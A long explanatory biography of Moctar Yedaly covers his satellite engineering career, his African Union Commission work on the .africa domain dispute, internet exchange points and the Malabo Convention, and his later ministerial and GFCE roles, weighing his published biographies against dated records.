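# Moctar Yedaly: a career in African telecommunications and digital policy

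## Education and satellite engineering before the African Union

Moctar Yedaly is a Mauritanian telecommunications engineer who worked for his country's post and telecommunications company and for two satellite organisations, Intelsat and RASCOM, before he worked for the African Union, the organisation of Africa's 55 states. From 2007 or 2008 until 2021 he led the Information Society Division of the African Union Commission, the Union's permanent secretariat in Addis Ababa, where he ran its work on telecommunications, internet and postal policy. In April 2022 he became Mauritania's minister of equipment and transport, according to the cabinet list in Financial Afrik's *Mauritanie Ghazouani reamenage son gouvernement liste et eclairages* (2022), and he later held the digital portfolio. Since July 2023 he has directed the Africa work of the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise (GFCE), a network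 of governments, companies and other bodies that coordinates help for states building up their cybersecurity.

Most published information about Yedaly comes from staff pages and speaker biographies of a paragraph or two. These usually rely on what the person supplies, so two that agree may share a source. Where they disagree, only a dated, independent record can settle the question, and there are few such records of his early career.

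### Degrees and schools

The Internet Society, a non-profit organisation that promotes an open internet, published the biography *Moctar Yedaly* while he was at the Commission. It describes him as a "telecom, satellite and computer engineer" with an MBA in international business, and as a graduate of George Washington University, the India-based Amity University and an "Institute of Informatics". The GFCE's later biography, also titled *Moctar Yedaly*, lists a master's in electrical engineering, a master's in telecoms and computers, and an MBA in international commerce, but does not name the schools.

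Neither biography matches the three degrees to the three schools or gives a year of graduation. The MBA is the best attested degree because it appears in both biographies, under slightly different names that are probably two translations of one title. George Washington University teaches both engineering and business, so its name does not show which subject he studied there. "Institute of Informatics" is too general to identify without a city or a country. One of the schools may also have given him a first degree that the GFCE leaves out, in which case the lists of schools and degrees would not correspond. According to the GFCE, he is fluent in Arabic, French, English, Russian and Wolof, a language of Senegal and southern Mauritania.

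### Mauritania, Intelsat and RASCOM

The GFCE says that "earlier in his career" Yedaly worked for Intelsat in the United States, RASCOM in Côte d'Ivoire and a company it calls Mauritania Post & Telecom. The Internet Society mentions only the first two. The GFCE gives no dates for these jobs, so their order is unknown. The Internet Society credited him with more than 20 years of international experience while he was still at the Commission, which he left in 2021, so his career began in about 2001 or earlier.

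Little is known about his tasks either. According to the GFCE, his early posts demonstrated expertise in satellite communications and network operations. The Internet Society similarly mentions managing networks, evaluating resources and preparing policy, but in a description of his whole career. Neither biography gives a job title, project or length of service for this period.

Governments founded Intelsat in 1964 to run a shared satellite system for international telecommunications that countries without a space programme could also use. It became a private company in 2001. Because Yedaly's time there is undated, it is unclear whether he worked for the intergovernmental organisation or its commercial successor. The GFCE's wording, "Intelsat Corporation", suggests the company, but this is weak evidence because the note is loosely written.

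These satellites orbit about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, where one orbit takes as long as one turn of the Earth. They therefore appear still from the ground, and a fixed dish can stay pointed at them. An earth station, which is a large dish connected to the national telephone exchange, sends calls up as a radio signal. A transponder on the satellite receives the signal, shifts it to another frequency so that the outgoing transmission does not drown out the incoming one, amplifies it and sends it down to a second earth station, perhaps thousands of kilometres away. Data travel the same way. No cable is needed between the two stations, which is a major advantage in a desert country. The drawbacks are cost and delay. The signal travels more than 70,000 kilometres up and down, so a word takes about a quarter of a second to arrive, and the speaker waits at least half a second for an answer.

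Satellite capacity was scarce and expensive, so much of the engineering went into sharing it. Hamadoun Touré, a Malian engineer who later headed the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, worked from 1986 to 1990 for Intelsat's assistance programme for developing countries. The ITU's *Secretary-General Hamadoun I. Touré* lists his projects there as the design of earth stations, feasibility studies for domestic satellite networks, and the introduction of two sharing techniques in several countries. With time division multiple access, several stations share one channel and take turns transmitting in brief, recurring slots. With demand assignment, a station has no permanent channel and takes one from a common pool only when somebody places a call, which suits a provincial town with a handful of calls an hour. Touré's career suggests what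 Intelsat's engineers did for African countries, but it is not evidence of what Yedaly did there.

Such links were very useful in Mauritania. SpaceDaily's *Cellular Operator Mattel Moves Traffic To Intelsat System* carries Intelsat's account of how the Mauritanian mobile operator Mattel moved all its traffic onto a single Intelsat satellite in order to expand. The network had nine sites at the time, and Intelsat had to upgrade all the modems, repoint the antennas and modernise other equipment before the switch. Eutelsat, another satellite operator with a commercial interest in the question, maintains that no land network could affordably serve everyone in a country with four million people and twice the area of France.

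African countries formed RASCOM, the Regional African Satellite Communication Organization, to depend less on suppliers like Intelsat. Calls between neighbouring African countries often passed through exchanges in Europe, and African operators paid for the detour. Rural areas, where a cable would never earn back its cost, had little service. RASCOM's first plan was for African countries to pool the transponders they used on Intelsat's satellites, so that one country's idle capacity could carry another's calls. Touré, who was in charge of Africa at Intelsat from 1990 to 1996, took part in that effort. The more ambitious plan was for African countries to have their own satellite, which was meant to give them some independence and bring telephone, television and internet service to rural areas.

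RASCOM is an intergovernmental body. The ITU's *Final List of Participants* (2009), from a regional meeting in Kampala, places it among the intergovernmental organisations operating satellite systems and gives an address in Abidjan. RascomStar-QAF, a private company registered in Mauritius, took on the satellite project under an agreement with RASCOM. The first satellite was launched in December 2007 but lost most of its working life to a helium leak. Its replacement followed in 2010 and, according to RascomStar's *Connecting the Unconnected* (2021), covers the whole continent from above 3 degrees east. In the same presentation, the company says that 45 African countries created it, a description that fits the intergovernmental RASCOM better than a private company.

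The original market was rural telephony. By 2021 RascomStar was looking for other business because it found governments slow to deal with and the price of satellite capacity in Africa had dropped by 60 per cent in a few years. It blamed the drop on overcapacity and competition, which meant the scarcity behind the original plan had largely gone. Yedaly's biographies give him no part in this later phase. All of them place him at the Commission before 2010, so his work at RASCOM came before the present satellite was launched.

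### What a head of division can do

Yedaly became an official at the Commission, where an official's powers depend on how the Union is structured. Member states make the Union's decisions. Heads of state meet in the Assembly, foreign ministers usually meet in the Executive Council, and ministers for particular fields meet in specialised technical committees. The African Union lists the Commission, its secretariat, as a separate organ. Eight elected leaders now head the Commission, and the last two joined after a vote that the African Union (2025) announced in July 2025.

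At the African Union Commission, commissioners oversee departments, which are split into divisions. Capacity4dev's *Joint Africa-EU Strategy Reference Group Meeting on Infrastructure* (2016), a participant list from February 2016 on the European Commission's website for development cooperation, lists Yedaly as head of the Information Society Division. The African Union Commission's delegation also included a special assistant to the commissioner for infrastructure and energy, and the director for infrastructure and energy, Aboubakari Baba-Moussa. The acting head of the Energy Division held the post parallel to Yedaly's. Five more officials had titles in telecommunications, information technology or broadcasting, and a sixth was project officer for AXIS, a project on internet exchange points, where networks hand local traffic to one another directly.

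The list gives no reporting lines, but its titles place a director and a commissioner above Yedaly. The GFCE and the Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Advancing Regional Cybersecurity*, a set of speaker biographies from an American defence institution, both call his unit a department, which is one level too high.

The African Union's *Report of Experts* (2008) shows most clearly how the Commission's staff turned an idea into policy. It records a meeting in Cairo that May, where experts from 30 member states prepared a conference of their communications ministers. With the help of consultants, the Commission had produced a study on harmonising telecommunications rules across the continent and another on postal policy, and its representative presented both. The experts praised the telecommunications study, but asked for more recent data and measurable objectives, and wanted the Commission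 to be the "driving force" in carrying out the plan. They then recommended that the ministers adopt the framework. On postal policy, they asked the Commission for further studies.

The ministers' conference had an action plan for what it called the knowledge economy, with 11 flagship projects awaiting endorsement. Commission staff were working with the European Union to find funds for five projects, three of them from that list. The experts could only recommend the 11 projects, and the three agreed on with the European Union, to their ministers. According to an African Union concept note for one such meeting, which the Commission organised, the Assembly decided in February 2009 that ministers and experts in each field should meet every two years.

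A head of division in this system can draft a text or hire someone to draft it, bring governments together to discuss it, and keep a donor's project running. This gives him real influence, since ministers mostly start from the draft in front of them, but he cannot adopt a policy or make law for a member state. A treaty he drafts binds only the states that ratify it. According to the Internet Governance Forum's *Moctar Yedaly*, a speaker page from the United Nations' yearly meeting on internet policy, he led training and capacity-building programmes with the European Union, the US State Department, Luxembourg, the Internet Society and Microsoft, which fits this role well. The GFCE goes further and calls him the "father" of the Malabo Convention, the Union's treaty on cybersecurity and personal data, and the "main player" in the award of the .africa internet domain. Taken literally, both descriptions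 credit him with more than a head of division has the power to do.

### 2007 or 2008

The biographies disagree about when Yedaly took charge of the unit. The GFCE says he led it from 2007 to 2021, the Africa Center says 2008 to 2021, and the Internet Society says "since 2008". The agreement on 2008 is weak evidence because the biographies may share a source. The Internet Society's date deserves somewhat more weight because its biography appeared while he held the post. The Africa Center's date deserves less because its biography also lists him as a minister from 2021, months before the cabinet list of April 2022.

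The Cairo meeting took place in May 2008, when a Commission document could help date Yedaly's arrival. The African Union's account of it names Baba-Moussa, who was already director and spoke at the opening, but attributes the presentations to an unnamed "representative of the Commission". Fourteen months later, the ITU's list for Kampala includes only one participant from the Commission, a senior policy officer called Moustapha Mamy Diaby. Yedaly's absence from that list doesn't show that he had yet to take office, since a head of division may well send a colleague and all the biographies have him in office by July 2009. The list of February 2016 confirms his title but is some eight years too late to date his arrival. *Moctar Yedaly*, from the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, gives his position as head of Information Society for a webcast on Africa's digital transformation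 during the coronavirus pandemic, which is consistent with a departure in 2021.

He may have joined the Commission in 2007 and taken over the division in 2008, which would account for both dates, but that is a guess. On this evidence, 2008 is slightly more likely. A letter of appointment or a staff list from either year would show which date is correct.

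## The .africa domain and internet exchange points

Yedaly was running a division by August 2010, when he summarised the Commission's work for experts from 22 member states in Abuja, Nigeria. The African Union's *Report of Experts’ Session* (2010) calls him head of the Telecommunications and Post Division, probably an older name for the Information Society Division. The agenda included .africa, an internet domain for the whole continent, and the African Internet Exchange System (AXIS), a plan to keep African internet traffic within Africa. The Commission worked on both projects for most of the decade. The report does not name the presenter of either.

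### The rules for a regional domain

A top-level domain is the last part of an internet address, such as .org. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit organisation in California, chooses the registry for each one, which operates the domain and keeps its list of names. In 2012 ICANN took applications for new domains. An applicant had to pass an evaluation, overcome any objections and sign a contract with ICANN before ICANN could delegate the domain. Delegation adds the domain to the root zone, the master directory that computers rely on to find every top-level domain. Until then, no address ending in .africa could work, regardless of who held the contract.

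The International Centre for Dispute Resolution's *Final Declaration* (2015), the ruling in the later dispute, sets out ICANN's account of the additional rules for applicants seeking the name of a region. At least 60 per cent of the region's national governments had to support the application in writing, which for 54 African countries means 33. No more than one government or public authority could object in writing. A government could endorse several applicants, and a panel checked the letters. In effect, the rules let governments decide who could run a domain in their region's name.

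### Two bidders

Companies from outside Africa tried to obtain .africa in 2000, and a few African professionals opposed them. The bidder in the later dispute, DotConnectAfrica, was an African non-profit trust under Mauritian law with its main office in Nairobi. According to a background note on the news site Modern Ghana, which gives the Commission's view, the trust's interest in the domain dated from 2007 and the trust was largely the work of one person.

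In August 2009 the Commission's chairman, Jean Ping, wrote to DotConnectAfrica offering to help it win over governments. That November, African communications ministers resolved to set up .africa themselves. On 7 August 2010, in Abuja, they asked the Commission to establish the "structure and modalities" of the project, much as the experts there had recommended. The Commission then announced that it supported no individual or organisation and would look for a registry. Domain Incite's *African Union yanks .africa bid support, seeks registries* pointed out that the announcement glossed over Ping's letter.

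In October 2011 the ministers also asked ICANN to reserve the name for an operator of the African Union's choice. ICANN refused because its rules did not allow this, but explained how governments could support or oppose applicants. The Commission meanwhile held a tender, which DotConnectAfrica refused to enter. The winner was UniForum, a South African company that later traded as ZA Central Registry (ZACR). DotConnectAfrica's founder, Sophia Bekele, maintains in *Africa Commentary Series* that ZACR was the only participant. If so, the tender drew no competition, partly because DotConnectAfrica boycotted it.

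DotConnectAfrica applied to ICANN anyway in March 2012 and attached its 2009 endorsement. According to TechCentral, it had to explain that it had applied for ".dotafrica" by mistake and meant ".africa".

### The governments' objection and the independent review

Sixteen African governments filed Early Warnings against the application. These notices signal that a government sees a problem with a bid, but do not block it by themselves. The Commission filed its own in November 2012, calling the bid an "Unwarranted Interference and Intrusion", as CircleID's *African Union Commission Formally Objects Through GAC to DotConnectAfrica’s Application for .africa* (2012) reported. On 10 April 2013, in Beijing, ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee advised against the application by consensus, meaning that no member present opposed the advice. Such advice creates a strong presumption that ICANN should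 reject an application, and a committee of its board rejected this one on 4 June.

DotConnectAfrica asked ICANN to reconsider, lost, and sought an independent review in October 2013. In such a review, outside arbitrators judge whether ICANN's board has followed its own rules. ICANN signed a contract with ZACR on 24 March 2014, before the review had ended and one day after DotConnectAfrica had asked it to hold off. In May the arbitrators ordered ICANN to stop processing any application for .africa until they had ruled.

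DotConnectAfrica argued that ICANN had helped the Commission to keep the domain for itself. When ICANN could not reserve the name, it had told the Commission how to use the governments' committee instead. The Commission then joined that committee as a member and worked through it against the only competitor to the company it had chosen. DotConnectAfrica also disputed the consensus, because Kenya's adviser to the committee, Sammy Buruchara, had objected by email. It further complained that ICANN's staff had drafted a letter of support for the Commission to use.

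ICANN replied that it had only explained public rules. Kenya's official representative was in Beijing and raised no objection, and Buruchara had chaired DotConnectAfrica's advisory board. According to Domain Incite, ICANN said it would have drafted a letter for DotConnectAfrica too if that bid had had government support. ICANN's strongest point was that DotConnectAfrica lacked the support of 60 per cent of governments. DotConnectAfrica came close to conceding this when it asked for 18 more months to collect endorsements, or for ICANN to accept one from the United Nations Economic Commission for Africa as sufficient.

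The arbitrators found unanimously for DotConnectAfrica on 9 July 2015, but on narrower grounds. Heather Dryden, who had chaired the governments' committee, testified that it had given no reasons for its objection and was not required to. Asked about the Commission's rights as a member, she spoke of "creative ambiguity" and said, "We leave things unclear so we don't have conflict." The committee had also given DotConnectAfrica no chance to defend itself before deciding. The arbitrators held that ICANN's board should have investigated before rejecting the bid, and that it breached its duty of fairness by not doing so.

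They did not rule on the charge of collusion or award DotConnectAfrica the domain. They recommended that ICANN finish evaluating its application and keep .africa out of the root zone in the meantime, but did not recommend the extra 18 months. ICANN (2015) accepted both recommendations on 16 July.

The Commission was angry at the delay and in August described itself and ZACR as victims of a "dysfunctional accountability process", according to Murphy's *African Union slams “dysfunctional” IRP* (2015). Yedaly also spoke publicly against further delay. Digital Watch's *Dot Africa gTLD* reports that he closed a meeting on .africa by urging that nobody extend the process beyond a mid-January 2016 deadline.

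### The California lawsuit and the opening

In March 2016 ICANN cleared ZACR to operate the domain, and DotConnectAfrica went to court in California. A federal court issued a temporary restraining order on 4 March and a preliminary injunction on 12 April, which barred ICANN from delegating .africa while the case continued. ITWeb quotes the court as writing that the evidence "suggests ICANN intended to deny DCA's application based on pretext".

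In this case, ICANN argued that delay would harm Africans' efforts to take part in the internet economy, and supported the argument with a written declaration from Yedaly. The court gave his declaration "little weight", reasoning that the Commission's relationship with ZACR and interest in avoiding delay created a conflict of interest. It did not find that he had said anything untrue. Domaining Africa, a site sympathetic to DotConnectAfrica, reproduces the passage from the court's decision.

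The case later moved to a state court, where Judge Halm refused a further injunction. Media Rights Agenda reported his reasoning that ICANN could transfer the domain later if DotConnectAfrica won, and that money could compensate for any loss in the meantime. ZACR had documented what the delay was costing it. An African Union press release prematurely announced that the legal process had "ended", while DotConnectAfrica was still claiming damages. In 2021, the California Court of Appeal upheld judgment for ICANN, holding that DotConnectAfrica could not sue after persuading the arbitrators that it could not take the dispute to court.

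ICANN delegated .africa to ZACR in February 2017, six and a half years after the Abuja meeting. The African Union (2017) began a promotional tour for the domain at its July summit in Addis Ababa. By June 2025 the domain had more than 55,000 active names, according to ICANN's *africa* (2025). That is a small number for a continent of well over a billion people, though *africa* presents it as a success.

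### Yedaly's part in .africa

The Internet Governance Forum calls Yedaly the "main actor" behind .africa, and the GFCE calls him the "main player". His court declaration is good evidence that he mattered, since it shows that ICANN's side relied on him to speak about African interests. He also received an award for his work on the domain at a ceremony in Johannesburg during an ICANN meeting. The African Union's announcement, *Le champion de DotAfrica honoré a une cérémonie de remise des prix* (30 June 2017), calls him the champion of .africa, though the African Union was praising its own official. According to the English version, he credited "the continued hard work and determination of the AUC Staff" and the Commission's leadership in his speech.

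The evidence supports his own account better than it supports the biographies. Ministers gave the Commission its mandate, sixteen governments filed warnings, and the governments' committee issued the advice that stopped DotConnectAfrica in 2013. When the state court refused the injunction, Elham Ibrahim, the commissioner for infrastructure and energy, spoke for the Commission. Yedaly may well have been the Commission's most important official on the project day to day, but that would not make him the main actor overall.

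The Africa Center for Strategic Studies' biography goes further, crediting him with a transfer of the domain's governance "from a private company to the African Union", but no such transfer took place. Nobody operated .africa before February 2017. DotConnectAfrica was only an applicant, and ZACR held a contract for a domain that did not yet work. When .africa opened, its operator was ZACR, a private non-profit company. The African Union's influence comes from having chosen ZACR and from a pan-African steering committee that oversaw the application and launch. The biography may mean that the Commission defeated a private bidder, which would be a fair description of the result.

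### Keeping local traffic local

Internet traffic between African networks often went through Europe, sometimes even when both networks were in the same city. AXIS addressed this problem, as RASCOM had done for telephone calls.

Suppose a student in Nouakchott who uses provider A emails a friend across town whose mailbox is on a server at provider B. The two providers have no direct link, so A hands the message to the foreign carrier that connects it to the rest of the internet. The message travels by undersea cable to, say, Paris, where A's carrier meets B's, and then back to Nouakchott. Both providers pay for international capacity to deliver a local message. If the cable route is 5,000 kilometres each way, the detour adds about a twentieth of a second. That hardly matters for an email, but a web page or a video call needs many messages in both directions, and the delays add up.

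An internet exchange point removes the detour. A and B each run a line to a shared switch, a device that passes data between the networks plugged into it. Their routers exchange lists of the addresses each network serves. When the student's email reaches A's router, the router finds the address of B's server on the list and sends the message through the switch. The message reaches B in perhaps a thousandth of a second, and neither provider pays a foreign carrier for it. The exchange doesn't help traffic to a website whose only server is in Europe. It also works only if competing providers agree to connect and share the running costs, so persuading them is as important as installing the equipment.

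This is why AXIS spent so much effort on training. In August 2012 the Commission chose the Internet Society to run 60 workshops in 30 countries, half on organising an exchange and half on building and operating one (Internet Society, 2012). A second contract, announced in February 2014, covered regional exchange points and carriers that would link countries (Internet Society, 2014). Nigeria's exchange, IXPN, won the Commission's competition to serve as the regional exchange for West Africa. AXIS's backers in Luxembourg had approved a budget of US$6,676,400 by August 2010, and the Commission signed an agreement with Luxembourg's development agency, LuxDev, on 6 May 2011. Luxembourg and the EU-Africa Infrastructure Trust Fund paid for the project, which ran until the end of 2018, according to LuxDev's *African Internet eXchange System (AXIS)*.

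Yedaly's own role in AXIS is harder to separate from his division's. The Internet Governance Forum credits him with leading training programmes. These probably include the AXIS workshops, since the partners the Forum lists include the project's funders and its trainer.

According to the African Union (2017), the number of member states with an exchange point rose from 18 to 32 with the project's support, and 553 people received certificates in the technical work. It is uncertain how much of the increase AXIS caused. The Internet Society's *Interconnection and Traffic exchange* (2017) attributes the growth to the Society's work with AXIS, AFRINIC (which distributes internet addresses in Africa) and PCH (a non-profit that supports exchange points). Some of the 14 countries that gained an exchange point might have built one without the project. The count also does not measure traffic, so a country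 with one small, little-used exchange counts the same as one whose providers all connect.

LuxDev's *Mid-Term Evaluation* (2017) comes closer to assessing quality. On a scale from 1 (excellent) to 6 (failure), the evaluators gave AXIS a 2 for relevance, a 3 for both effectiveness and efficiency, and a 4 for sustainability, the prospect that its results would last once the funding ended.

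## The Malabo Convention and the African Union's digital strategy

During the dispute over .africa, Yedaly's division was also working on the African Union Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection. Heads of state adopted it in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, in June 2014, and it is known as the Malabo Convention. States that ratify it commit to passing laws on electronic transactions, personal data, cybersecurity and cybercrime. It came into force only in June 2023, when Yedaly was a minister in Mauritania.

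### What a state must do

The treaty (African Union, 2014) begins with electronic transactions. A state must let people trade online freely, except in gambling, legal representation and the work of notaries. Online sellers must give their name, address and registration details, and may send marketing messages only to people who have agreed to receive them. Customers must be able to check an order and its price before confirming it. An electronic document has the same force in court as paper if its author is identifiable and nobody could have altered it unnoticed.

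Each state must pass a personal data privacy law and set up an independent authority to enforce it. A mobile-money company that wants to identify its customers by fingerprint, for example, needs the authority's permission first, because fingerprints are biometric data. It must tell customers why it wants the prints, who will receive them and how long it will keep them. Customers can ask to see their data and have errors corrected. If the company wants to store the prints outside Africa, it must choose a country with adequate privacy protection or get the authority's approval. A company that ignores an official warning risks a fine or the loss of its permission. Governments, however, can process data without consent for tasks in the public interest.

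The chapter on cybersecurity requires states to have a national policy, a strategy and institutions that respond to attacks. States must also make it a crime to break into computers, intercept private data, commit computer fraud, or spread child pornography or racist material online. Judges must have the power to order a company to preserve data for up to two years.

The rules on cooperation between countries are weaker. If a Mauritanian investigator needs a bank's records from Ghana, the convention does not itself oblige Ghana to supply them. It only commits states without an agreement on legal assistance to encourage the signing of one. Cooperation must also respect double criminality, the principle that an act is a crime in both countries.

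### From request to adoption

In November 2009, communications ministers resolved to set up .africa and asked the African Union Commission to develop a convention jointly with the United Nations Economic Commission for Africa (UNECA). The African Union Commission's *African Union Convention on Cybersecurity and Personal Data Protection* (2018), a presentation by the policy officer Souhila Amazouz, quotes the ministers' request, which already included electronic transactions, cybersecurity and personal data. The breadth that critics later attacked therefore came from the ministers. Heads of state endorsed the request in early 2010.

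The two bodies issued a first version, the African Union Commission's *Draft African Union Convention on the Establishment of a Credible Legal Framework* (2011), in January 2011. They built on work UNECA had already begun with two West African regional organisations to harmonise such laws. Between November 2011 and June 2012, participants discussed the draft at workshops in Libreville, Abidjan and Addis Ababa, each for a different part of the continent. Experts met in August to finish it, and communications ministers then endorsed it. The African Union Commission's *Draft African Union Convention on the Establishment of a Legal Framework* (2012), dated September, still offers two alternative titles.

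Groups outside government had played little part in this, and their opposition came late. In 2013 a technology-law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi petitioned Kenya's parliament against the draft with Google's backing, according to ITWeb Africa's *Kenyan bid to stop 'flawed' AU cybersecurity convention*. The centre wanted an African convention, but it wanted the draft substantially revised because it feared for privacy and free expression and thought judges were given too much power. Van Zyl (2014) reported in *Adoption of 'flawed' AU cybersecurity convention postponed* that one clause let judges order the interception of private communications in the "public interest".

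Kenyan and Ugandan internet groups went through the draft clause by clause on mailing lists that November. Githaiga compiled their comments in *A Report of the Online Debate on Africa Union Convention on Cybersecurity* (2013) for the Commission, whose drafters had agreed to receive them. Heads of state had planned to vote in January 2014, but technical delays and the opposition postponed the vote. A researcher at the Strathmore centre told van Zyl that Yedaly's "info society division" at the African Union had been "kind enough to entertain our petition". The division gave the Kenyans until May to submit a joint memorandum.

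Experts from justice ministries reviewed the convention on 12 and 13 May 2014. Access Now, a digital rights group, complained in *Africa moves towards a common cyber security legal framework* that outsiders could not see the result and so could not tell whether it addressed their concerns. The Assembly adopted the convention on 27 June.

*The Zimbabwean* judged the adopted version an improvement on the earlier one. Its preamble cites the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which the 2011 preamble did not, and its articles require states to respect privacy and free expression when they pass cybersecurity laws. But several clauses that the Kenyans and Ugandans had questioned remained. A judge may still settle disputes over electronic evidence "by all possible means", where they had suggested "all legal means". The data protection authority must still report to the courts "certain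 types of offences", which the convention does not specify. Investigating judges can have communications recorded in real time where "information needs so require", a test hardly stricter than the public interest.

### Yedaly's part in the convention

The GFCE calls Yedaly the "father" of the convention. The Internet Governance Forum describes him as "instrumental in crafting and adopting" it, and the Africa Center for Strategic Studies credits him with a "leading role" in its development. But the covers of the 2011 and 2012 drafts name only UNECA and the Commission.

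*Continental Cyber Security Policymaking* (Sambuli, Ifeanyi-Ajufo and colleagues, 2023) calls him "a key coordinator of the process". The paper summarises an online discussion in which Yedaly himself told the convention's history, so it is not independent of him, but "coordinator" fits the other evidence much better than "father". Ministers ordered the convention, UNECA shared the drafting, government experts revised it, and heads of state adopted it. Yedaly's division dealt with the objections and probably did much of the organising over nearly five years, which was important work but does not make him the convention's author.

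### The fifteenth ratification

Signing a treaty only shows a government's support. To ratify or accede to it, the government usually needs parliament's approval and must then deposit a formal document with the Commission. The convention was to take effect 30 days after the fifteenth deposit.

In 2015 the ministers' technical committee asked the Commission to follow up on ratifications and told states to hurry, according to African Union (2016). Senegal made the first deposit in August 2016. ENA's *AU Urges Member States to Ratify Malabo Convention* (2018) reports that Amani Abou-Zeid, the commissioner for infrastructure and energy, called for immediate ratification at a forum in October 2018. Guinea made the third deposit around then. The official list, African Union (2024), shows ten deposits by March 2021 and an eleventh that October. When Yedaly left the Commission that year, the convention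 was still at least four deposits short of the number it needed to enter into force.

Côte d'Ivoire made the fourteenth deposit on 3 April 2023. Mauritania, which had signed the convention in 2015, ratified it on 19 April and made the fifteenth deposit on 9 May, completing the number required, according to the same list. The convention came into force on 8 June. Sambuli and colleagues credit Yedaly, by then Mauritania's digital minister, with advocating for the ratification, which is plausible.

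They also credit him with advocating for a "fourteenth signature" from The Gambia in 2022. The Gambia signed that December, but signatures do not count towards the fifteen. It had still not ratified when allAfrica's *Gambia* reported an appeal by the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights in October 2025.

The current number of parties is uncertain. The official list had 16 in July 2024, after São Tomé and Príncipe joined, and Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025) still counted 16 in October 2025. Youth Democracy Cohort's *The Malabo Convention* (2026), a campaign page, gives 20 without naming them. The number has probably grown, since We Are Tech Africa's *Madagascar Joins the Malabo Convention on Cyber Security* reports the accession of Madagascar, which is not on the 2024 list. The higher figure may also include countries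 that have approved the convention domestically but not yet deposited their ratification documents. On either count, most of the Union's 55 members are not parties.

### Criticism and replies

The absence of the largest states weakens the convention most, because a treaty on cross-border crime is of little use when the other country has not joined. EU Cyber Direct's *Africa's Cybersecurity Treaty Enters into Force* reported in 2023 that Egypt, Algeria, Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya, Morocco and Ethiopia had not ratified it. Kenya's cabinet approved the convention in 2025, but it was still awaiting National Assembly approval in September 2026, according to Naliaka's *Stakeholders urge ratification of Malabo Convention for effective digital governance in Kenya* (2026). Many of the Kenyans involved think their country's own laws are more modern than the convention.

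Abdul-Hakeem Ajijola, who chairs the African Union's cybersecurity expert group, blamed the delay partly on ignorance. His group found that many officials did not know why the convention mattered, or that it had opt-out clauses for matters of sovereignty. According to Sambuli and colleagues, he also pointed out that the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on cybercrime, had been slow too. The comparison is weak because Budapest took three years from adoption to entry into force and Malabo took nine, though Budapest needed only five ratifications.

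EU Cyber Direct also objects that the drafting was closed and that the treaty combines three subjects. Many African countries have separate laws on cybersecurity and data protection, and a government that agrees with one chapter must also accept the others. The ministers' 2009 request explains why the subjects were combined but does not resolve this objection. The complaint that the convention seeks to abolish gambling is less convincing, because the clause, as worded, only excludes gambling from the freedom to trade online and does not require a ban.

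The convention's age is a more serious problem. The 2011 draft was written with government services in mind, and mobile money has since become central to African finance. Youth Democracy Cohort notes that the convention does not define a "personal data breach" and needs adapting to artificial intelligence. Still, it covers more than critics sometimes acknowledge. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, falls under its provisions on obstructing computer systems and on extortion involving data. It also forbids basing decisions that legally affect a person solely on automated profiling. Any party can propose amendments, which the Kenyan policy brief that Naliaka describes cites as a reason to join first and fix the gaps afterwards.

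According to Chatham House, several African countries cited the Malabo Convention's inadequacy as a reason for supporting the United Nations' newer convention on cybercrime.

allAfrica's *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (2026) argues that Africa has enough legal frameworks and lacks institutions that can act on them together. Its best evidence is a police operation that Interpol coordinated between June and August 2025. Authorities from 18 African countries and the United Kingdom made 1,209 arrests and recovered $97.4 million. On the official count of 16 parties, at least two of those African countries were outside the convention, so police can cooperate without it. They still need lawful powers and admissible evidence, as allAfrica acknowledges, and good national laws can supply both. Sambuli and colleagues report that a number of countries wrote theirs in line with Malabo,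 which may prove to be its main effect.

### The Digital Transformation Strategy

In February 2020 the Union's Executive Council endorsed a much broader plan, the Digital Transformation Strategy for Africa (2020–2030). Its main aim is a single digital market by 2030, in which people and companies can trade online across the continent under compatible rules. It also aims for everyone to have affordable internet access by then, at six megabits per second or more (enough for a video call), through a device made in Africa that costs no more than $100.

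The strategy relies on governments to provide suitable laws, networks and training, support new companies, and bring digital technology into fields such as health, education and farming. Cybersecurity is one of its cross-cutting themes, so the strategy depends partly on the kind of laws the Malabo Convention prescribes. At the time, the convention had fewer than half of the fifteen ratifications it needed. The strategy needs no ratification, which made it quicker to adopt but leaves the Union with no legal means of holding governments to the targets.

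The Internet Governance Forum and the Africa Center for Strategic Studies credit Yedaly with much the same role in the digital strategy as in the convention. The Commission prepared the strategy with UNECA, the African Development Bank, the ITU and other partners. Yedaly headed the division responsible, so it is plausible that he had a leading role in that work.

### Public statements and departure

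Yedaly promoted these policies at conferences. The African Union Commission's *Discours du représentant de la Commission de l'Union Africaine* is an undated speech in French to a West African conference on cybercrime law, attributed to him in its file name. He told the delegates that most member states had not yet adapted their laws to computer crime. He described the Malabo and Budapest conventions as complementary and praised Senegal for putting both before its parliament in the same session. He said the Commission should promote Malabo as actively as the Council of Europe promoted Budapest, but that member states had a "vital" role in ratifying it. This view gives the Commission less power than his biographies suggest. He also said that these were the only two such conventions in the world, but the Arab League had adopted one in 2010.

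He also spoke on the Wilson Center's webcast during the pandemic. In the July 2023 online discussion, by then a minister, he said that African leaders had barely mentioned cybersecurity in their speeches, even those on digital transformation.

Artificial intelligence (AI) reached the Commission's agenda in his last years there. In October 2019, communications ministers meeting in Sharm El-Sheikh, Egypt, called for a working group to study a common African position on it. The request probably passed through his division, which handled digital policy, but his own role is unclear. The Executive Council endorsed a continental AI strategy in July 2024, after he had left in 2021.

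## Minister in Mauritania and director of the GFCE's Africa work

Yedaly went from the Commission to the GFCE, where he has now worked twice. The GFCE welcomed him to its secretariat as Africa Program Director in an announcement dated 7 May 2021 on its Africa page. Martin Koyabe joined at the same time to run a joint project with the African Union, and Bernard Brian-Cudjoe joined to liaise with the Commission. Yedaly probably knew the GFCE well by then, because the Commission had hosted the GFCE's annual meeting in Addis Ababa in 2019 and work on the joint project had begun in October 2020, before he left the Commission.

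He was still at the GFCE on 10 December 2021, when he chaired its session at that year's Internet Governance Forum. In the captioned transcript, IGF (2021), he says he has been "given the honor to oversee the GFCE Africa program". Digital Watch's *GFCE 2021* (2021) gives him the same title as the May announcement. The GFCE's current biography omits this first period and gives July 2023 as his start date. None of his biographies mentions an advisory or industry post between the Commission and the government. It is unclear whether he stayed at the GFCE until he became a minister on 1 April 2022.

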